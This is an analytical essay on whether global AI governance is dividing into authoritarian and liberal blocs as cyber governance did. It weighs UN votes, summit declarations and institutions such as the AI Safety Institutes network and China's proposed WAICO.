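The emphasis on sovereignty and the preference for the UN carry over almost unchanged from the code to AI governance. CADE's *SCO Tianjin Summit puts tech, AI, and digital governance high on the agenda* reports that the summit's general declaration combined cyber sovereignty with equal rights for all nations in governing the internet and AI. The equal-rights principle is close to clause 8 of the 2015 code, which gives every government an equal role.

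The content clause in China's Initiative is also a recognisable descendant of the code, closer to the 2015 version than the 2011 one because it concerns interference in other countries rather than helping them to censor. The Diplomat's *China Renews Its Pitch on AI Governance at World Internet Conference* (2023) links the Initiative's demand for respect for sovereignty to China's claim to a right to censor its own internet. But worry about content no longer separates autocracies from democracies very well. Tuchtfeld (2025), in *It's Worth to Look Beyond the Empires*, describes how a Brazilian Supreme Court judge requested the removal of thousands of social media posts and banned the platform X for ignoring such orders. According to Basu, India and Indonesia increasingly block content and shut down the internet. A clause against AI disinformation could therefore win support from governments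 that would have found the 2011 wording alarming.

The concern about supply chains has nearly reversed. In 2011 the sponsors feared depending on foreign technology that its makers could exploit. The United States has since restricted exports of the technology behind advanced AI, so in 2023 China feared losing access to it. In the Initiative, China therefore objects to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and claims "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries.

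Development was one of the last items in the code but is now one of the main topics. The SCO declaration is mostly about data centres, universities, training and investment. At Bishkek, China promised 100 technology cooperation projects over three years. China and its partners in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have had an AI development centre in Shanghai since January 2025, and Basu expects WAICO to build on it.

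The passages on testing and risk levels have no real counterpart in the code. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* argues that they mirror British and American proposals and leave room for collaboration with the West.

Defenders of the bloc prediction can reply that mild wording proves little. The Hitotsubashi Institute for Advanced Study's *Hollow Multilateralism* (2026) summarises a paper in which Daniëlle Flonk and Maria Debre argue that autocracies use liberal language to empty international rules of their content from within. Basu warns that a Chinese language model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest wherever a customer runs it, in which case China would not need a treaty clause on content. The older agenda also continues, since SCO leaders approved a new information security plan at Bishkek along with the AI measures.

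These replies are reasonable, and they make it hard to treat the AI texts as a sign that their sponsors have changed their aims. Still, the texts now devote much more space to technology access and development assistance than to content control. Poorer democracies want this access and assistance as much as poorer autocracies do, so agreement on them is weak evidence of an authoritarian bloc.

### Partners who want different things

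The premise that the same states have the same aims also depends on each camp being fairly united. Russia led on information security from 1998, but China wrote the main proposals on AI and would host any bloc that formed around them. The two already differed on the law of war in cyberspace. *Spreading Cyber-Autocracy?*, a study of the SCO and internet sovereignty, concludes that scholars put "too much emphasis on autocratic unity" and neglect lasting conflicts among autocracies. Russia and China did sponsor the code together despite their differences, but a joint letter to the UN takes much less commitment than joint institutions.

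The liberal side is in greater difficulty. In her book, Bradford hoped that the United States and the European Union would set aside their quarrels for "the joint battle to defeat digital authoritarian norms". Tuchtfeld, reviewing the book in 2025, thinks "quite the opposite" has happened. American officials now describe European content rules as censorship and threaten tariffs over them. Basu reports that the Trump administration left the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, and cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy. Bradford partly foresaw this, warning in the 2023 interview that cooperation depended on American elections.

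Flonk and colleagues treated earlier transatlantic disputes, such as those over data privacy, as arguments *within* the liberal sphere. That view was convincing while both sides agreed on what they were defending, but it is less so now that they disagree about content, the subject on which liberals were supposed to be united against the code. The French institute Ifri (2025) counts three AI "blocs" instead of two and writes of the "balkanization" of governance. If Ifri is right, AI governance may well divide, but not along the line that the cyber precedent suggests.

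### Forums, companies and chips

The fourth premise has some support in Chinese practice. Bradford explains that China prefers the UN because states are the main actors there and China can influence developing countries. Basu expects China to use WAICO to work out common positions before bringing them to the UN. Raymond and Sherman (2023), in *Authoritarian multilateralism in the global cyber regime complex*, describe a similar transformation of diplomacy over cyberspace.

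However, much of the rule-making on AI began elsewhere, in the G7, the OECD and a series of summits. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives and that about a hundred countries belonged to none. A country outside all of them has not joined a rival bloc. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected a mixture of binding and voluntary arrangements to emerge, some among governments and others with companies and civil society.

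AI also differs from the internet, which is one network whose users depend on a common system of names and addresses, so governments had to argue about it together. AI needs no such system. Chesterman adds that AI mostly changes activities, such as driving and shipping, for which countries already have laws. Governments can therefore differ on AI without disrupting a shared system, which makes divergence easier but gives them less reason to divide into groups.

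Power over AI is also more concentrated than power over cyberspace. Tikk notes that almost anyone can obtain the tools of cyberspace, and that governments struggle to control their use. In frontier AI, a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman stresses that states still have power over markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs. Advanced chips are one such input, and a government that can withhold them can impose conditions on other countries without winning a vote at the UN.

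Defenders of this argument can point out that the leading AI suppliers are American and Chinese. At the New Delhi summit in 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," meaning everything from chips upwards. The Strategist argues that where Chinese AI dominates a market, Chinese rules "become the default on the ground".

This may be the strongest argument for a divided order, but it no longer relies on the code as a precedent. Countries would be grouped by whose technology they buy, and Bradford observes that many choose Chinese equipment because it is affordable and available. A democracy could therefore end up in the Chinese bloc and an autocracy in the American one. Many countries would probably buy from both, and Bradford thinks a complete separation of semiconductor supply chains is "highly unlikely".

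Some dangers from AI would threaten every government. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists, who compared the need for cooperation with the Cold War effort to avoid nuclear war and asked for "clear red lines" beyond which developers would have to shut a system down. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. Defenders of the argument reply that this agreement is limited, and The Diplomat noted at the time that the declaration left most of the solutions to individual countries. Chesterman's comparison with climate change is also discouraging, since even a fairly clear scientific consensus has not made action easy.

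Shared danger does not guarantee cooperation, but the cyber talks are a poor reason to rule it out. The expert groups of 2013 and 2015 reached agreement despite the same divide, and the Paris Peace Forum's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025) treats two decades of cyber policy as a blueprint for cooperation on AI.

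## How states have aligned on AI so far

If AI governance is dividing into two blocs, the same states should vote together across different AI issues, and regime type should predict which group a government joins. Each group should also build its own institutions and stay out of the other's. Evidence against such a division would include democracies and autocracies regularly taking the same side, governments joining any institution open to them, or the leading member of a supposed bloc repeatedly voting against its partners.

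A resolution that every government accepts is poor evidence of trust between the camps, because governments usually give up nothing by accepting it. Governments also vote no for many reasons, including dislike of the sponsor, so a single divided vote is weak evidence of a bloc. The record is also short, since many governments have only recently needed a position on AI. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports the Assembly president's count that 128 delegations raised AI in the debate of September 2026, compared with five in 2022.

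### The Russian draft of November 2026

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The vote is the closest parallel so far to the cyber votes of 2018, when Russia also pressed its own text over Western objections. The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026). China, Russia's main partner on the code, voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it.

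The draft has 13 paragraphs and is much milder than the code. It excludes military uses and supports two existing UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its human rights clause, which Kommersant quotes, requires that rights "be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. This wording is close to that of the US-led resolution of 2024. The legal news agency RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) lists the other themes as technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, the digital divide and "digital sovereignty". Digital sovereignty recalls the code, but the list does not include harmful content.

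EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), based on the UN's press release, summarises objections from the 57 states that voted against the draft. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.

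According to RAPSI, whose account comes from the Russian mission, other delegations had accused Russia of setting up parallel talks, dwelling too much on open-source technology and quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue. Critics had also complained of selective quotation in the 2015 code and Russia's 2018 resolution. Russia says it then removed the most contentious provisions, as it had in 2018.

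Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, denied wanting to split the consensus on AI. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from Russian state media, he described the supporters in the vote as countries that did not want to be "dictated to by a handful of states and corporations", and accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology. He has an obvious interest in describing it this way, but Cuba argued in the committee that developing countries needed a real part in making AI and writing its rules, and many governments that are not friendly to Moscow would agree.

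EconoTimes gives the number of abstentions as 47, while the Russian reports give 42. The table uses 47, which is probably right because it brings the total to 183 states, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms that day. If only 42 states abstained, five fewer states took part in the AI vote than in that one.

| | Russian cyber draft, First Committee, 2018 | Russian AI draft, Second Committee, 2026 |
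|---|---|---|
| For | 109 | 79 |
| Against | 45 | 57 |
| Abstained | 16 | 47 |
| Share of recorded votes in favour | 64% | 43% |

On these figures Russia won again, but with less support. Opposition grew by 12 votes and abstentions nearly tripled. If the lower count of abstentions were correct, the share in favour would be 44%, which would not change the argument.

The two votes are only loosely comparable, however. Several governments backed Russia in 2018 mainly to get an open forum. In 2026 the forum already existed, so a government could want the UN to discuss AI and see no need for Russia's text. The two committees also deal with different subjects. Between the votes, Russia invaded Ukraine, which made it harder for some governments to support a Russian initiative regardless of its content. Nobody can tell from the vote totals how much each of these differences mattered.

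Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay joined the objectors in voting against. Apart from Paraguay, the states that voted against look much like the Western group that opposed Russia's cyber text in 2018, so one of the two predicted blocs arguably did appear.

The states that supported Russia's draft resolution on AI governance did not form an authoritarian camp. *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*'s *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), citing the TASS news agency, names Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the supporters. Mexico also voted in favour, but asked everyone to respect the mandates that the Assembly had given the panel and the dialogue. India, Brazil and Mexico are large democracies, and all three had also voted for Russia's cyber text in 2018. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the second dialogue, a reason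 unrelated to either camp's idea of the internet.

National income explains these votes about as well as regime type. The Second Committee handles trade, debt and aid, on which richer and poorer countries often disagree whatever their form of government. India, Brazil and Mexico fit that pattern, while Qatar, which is rich and autocratic, fits the regime-type explanation. Too few countries are named to choose confidently between the two, but the bloc prediction requires regime type to explain most of the voting, and here it does not.

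The 57 votes against the Russian draft are also hard to read as a rejection of Russia's aims. When the Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The other 55 opponents of the draft had supported, or at least not opposed, one of the two bodies it endorses. Their dispute with Russia seems to have been over who should speak for the two bodies and when. Such disputes can harden, though a single forum replaced the rival cyber forums of 2018 within three years.

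The committee's approval is not final. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December 2026.

### Texts that both sides accepted

Before November 2026, the main civilian AI texts at the UN had attracted very little opposition. The first AI agreement to include both the United States and China came outside the UN, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also signed. Russia, which had started the dispute over information security, did not take part.

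In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The United States led the resolution, and 123 countries co-sponsored it, including China (ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*). It states that people's offline rights also apply online, including "throughout the life cycle of artificial intelligence systems" (UN News, 2024). The code's sponsors had already said in 2015 that offline rights also apply online. The resolution also asked states to help developing countries catch up.

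China led a second resolution that July, on equal access to AI and help for poorer countries. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, including the United States, according to the South China Morning Post. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said afterwards that a "fragmented approach" to AI would benefit nobody. He also described the UN as the most inclusive place to govern AI, and China had taken the same position on the internet.

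The United States and China wrote these two resolutions with different emphases, but each sponsored the other's, unlike the United States and Russia with their rival texts of 2018. They could do this partly because neither resolution required any state to change its behavior. Both are non-binding, leave out military uses, and create no institution or enforcement procedure. China could endorse American wording on human rights without changing its censorship, and the United States could endorse equal opportunities without sharing any chips.

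The next step required slightly more of governments. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. It created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which gave governments institutions to fund, staff and disagree about. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations, and it may have helped that neither is a major AI power.

Smaller states have continued to borrow language across the supposed divide. Tajikistan, one of the four sponsors of the 2011 code, proposed a resolution that the General Assembly adopted on 31 August 2026. International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026) reports that it proclaims an International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, beginning in 2027. An international day commits governments to very little. But the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from the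 American-led resolution, and a government firmly attached to a rival vocabulary would probably have chosen different words.

### The United States on its own

By the time Tajikistan adopted the American phrase, the United States had turned against UN work on AI. The clearest case was its vote in February 2026 against the 40 experts the Secretary-General had recommended for three-year terms on the scientific panel. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Ukraine abstained because it objected to only one member, the Russian specialist in AI regulation Andrei Neznamov. The panel also has two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian.

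No European government voted against the panel, and neither did China or Russia. On a two-bloc view, that is the wrong way round, with the leading liberal power almost alone and its allies on the same side as its rivals or at least not opposing them. (About 70 states did not vote, so 117 is not quite the near-unanimity it may seem.)

Votes on military AI fit the pattern even less, because the states opposed have changed from one resolution to the next. These votes take place in the First Committee, where the cyber resolutions also began.

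| When | Subject | Votes against | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Late 2025 | AI in the military | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Late 2025 | AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 9 | Included France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | 2 | Paraguay, United States |

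The first row fits the bloc prediction fairly well, except that China did not join Russia. The second row does not fit it. The United States voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but changed sides in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The association links the change to President Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI.

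Russia's vote is odd because the 2011 code included a ban on spreading "information weapons". Russia now supports a larger UN role in civilian AI but votes against resolutions on military AI. Whatever its reasons, this combination suits a government that wants to influence other countries' technology while remaining free to use its own.

The Assembly voted 118 to 9 on nuclear weapons, and the United Nations lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic among the nine. The five opponents in the table all have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not officially acknowledge its own. Two are established democracies in the Western alliance, one is a democracy outside it, and two are among the world's harshest autocracies. A shared interest in keeping outsiders away from their arsenals is a simpler explanation for their votes than ideology.

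This may reflect only one American administration, and another could return to the positions of 2024. But if the liberal bloc exists only when a particular party holds the White House, it is not stable, and other governments would be unwise to plan on it. American votes at the UN are also a noisy measure of American views on AI, since the United States now votes no so often. In the committee session that approved Russia's AI draft, it opposed the text on sand and dust storms because that text referred to meetings held in Tehran, and EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that it voted against several other drafts that week. A year earlier, United Nations records show, only the United States and Argentina opposed the same committee's resolution on information technology for development.

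### Declarations and clubs outside the UN

Rival institutions would be better evidence of blocs than votes are, because joining one takes money and staff and may rule out other choices. The summits since Bletchley have not produced rival institutions. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and India signed the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused.

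The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is smaller. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), reports that six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call takes the multistakeholder form that the liberal side defended against the code, yet the United States did not sign it, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Six governments are too few to be a bloc, and the American companies that signed made commitments that their own government did not.

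The International Network of AI Safety Institutes comes closer to what the prediction describes. It links government bodies that test advanced models. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China. Most of them would have been on the Western side of any cyber vote, but Singapore and Kenya had voted for both the Russian and the American cyber texts in 2018. The network was also set up for technical work on measuring what models can do, and a country can use its methods without accepting a particular view of sovereignty.

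China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as the intended headquarters. Of all the projects so far, this one could most easily become the institution of a separate camp, since China would host it and could offer members training, computing capacity and money. Joining would not necessarily show political alignment, because a poor democracy might join just for the computing capacity. WAICO's membership would support the prediction that AI governance will split into blocs if most members were autocracies, or if members began to apply rules that conflicted with those of other bodies.

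It would also matter whether they stopped using the UN. China has shown no sign of wanting to stop. It sponsored one of the Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024 and co-sponsored the other, has two experts on the scientific panel, and voted in November 2026 for a text supporting both the panel and the dialogue. An organisation in Shanghai could help China gain more support at those meetings, but that support is useful only as long as the other side also attends.
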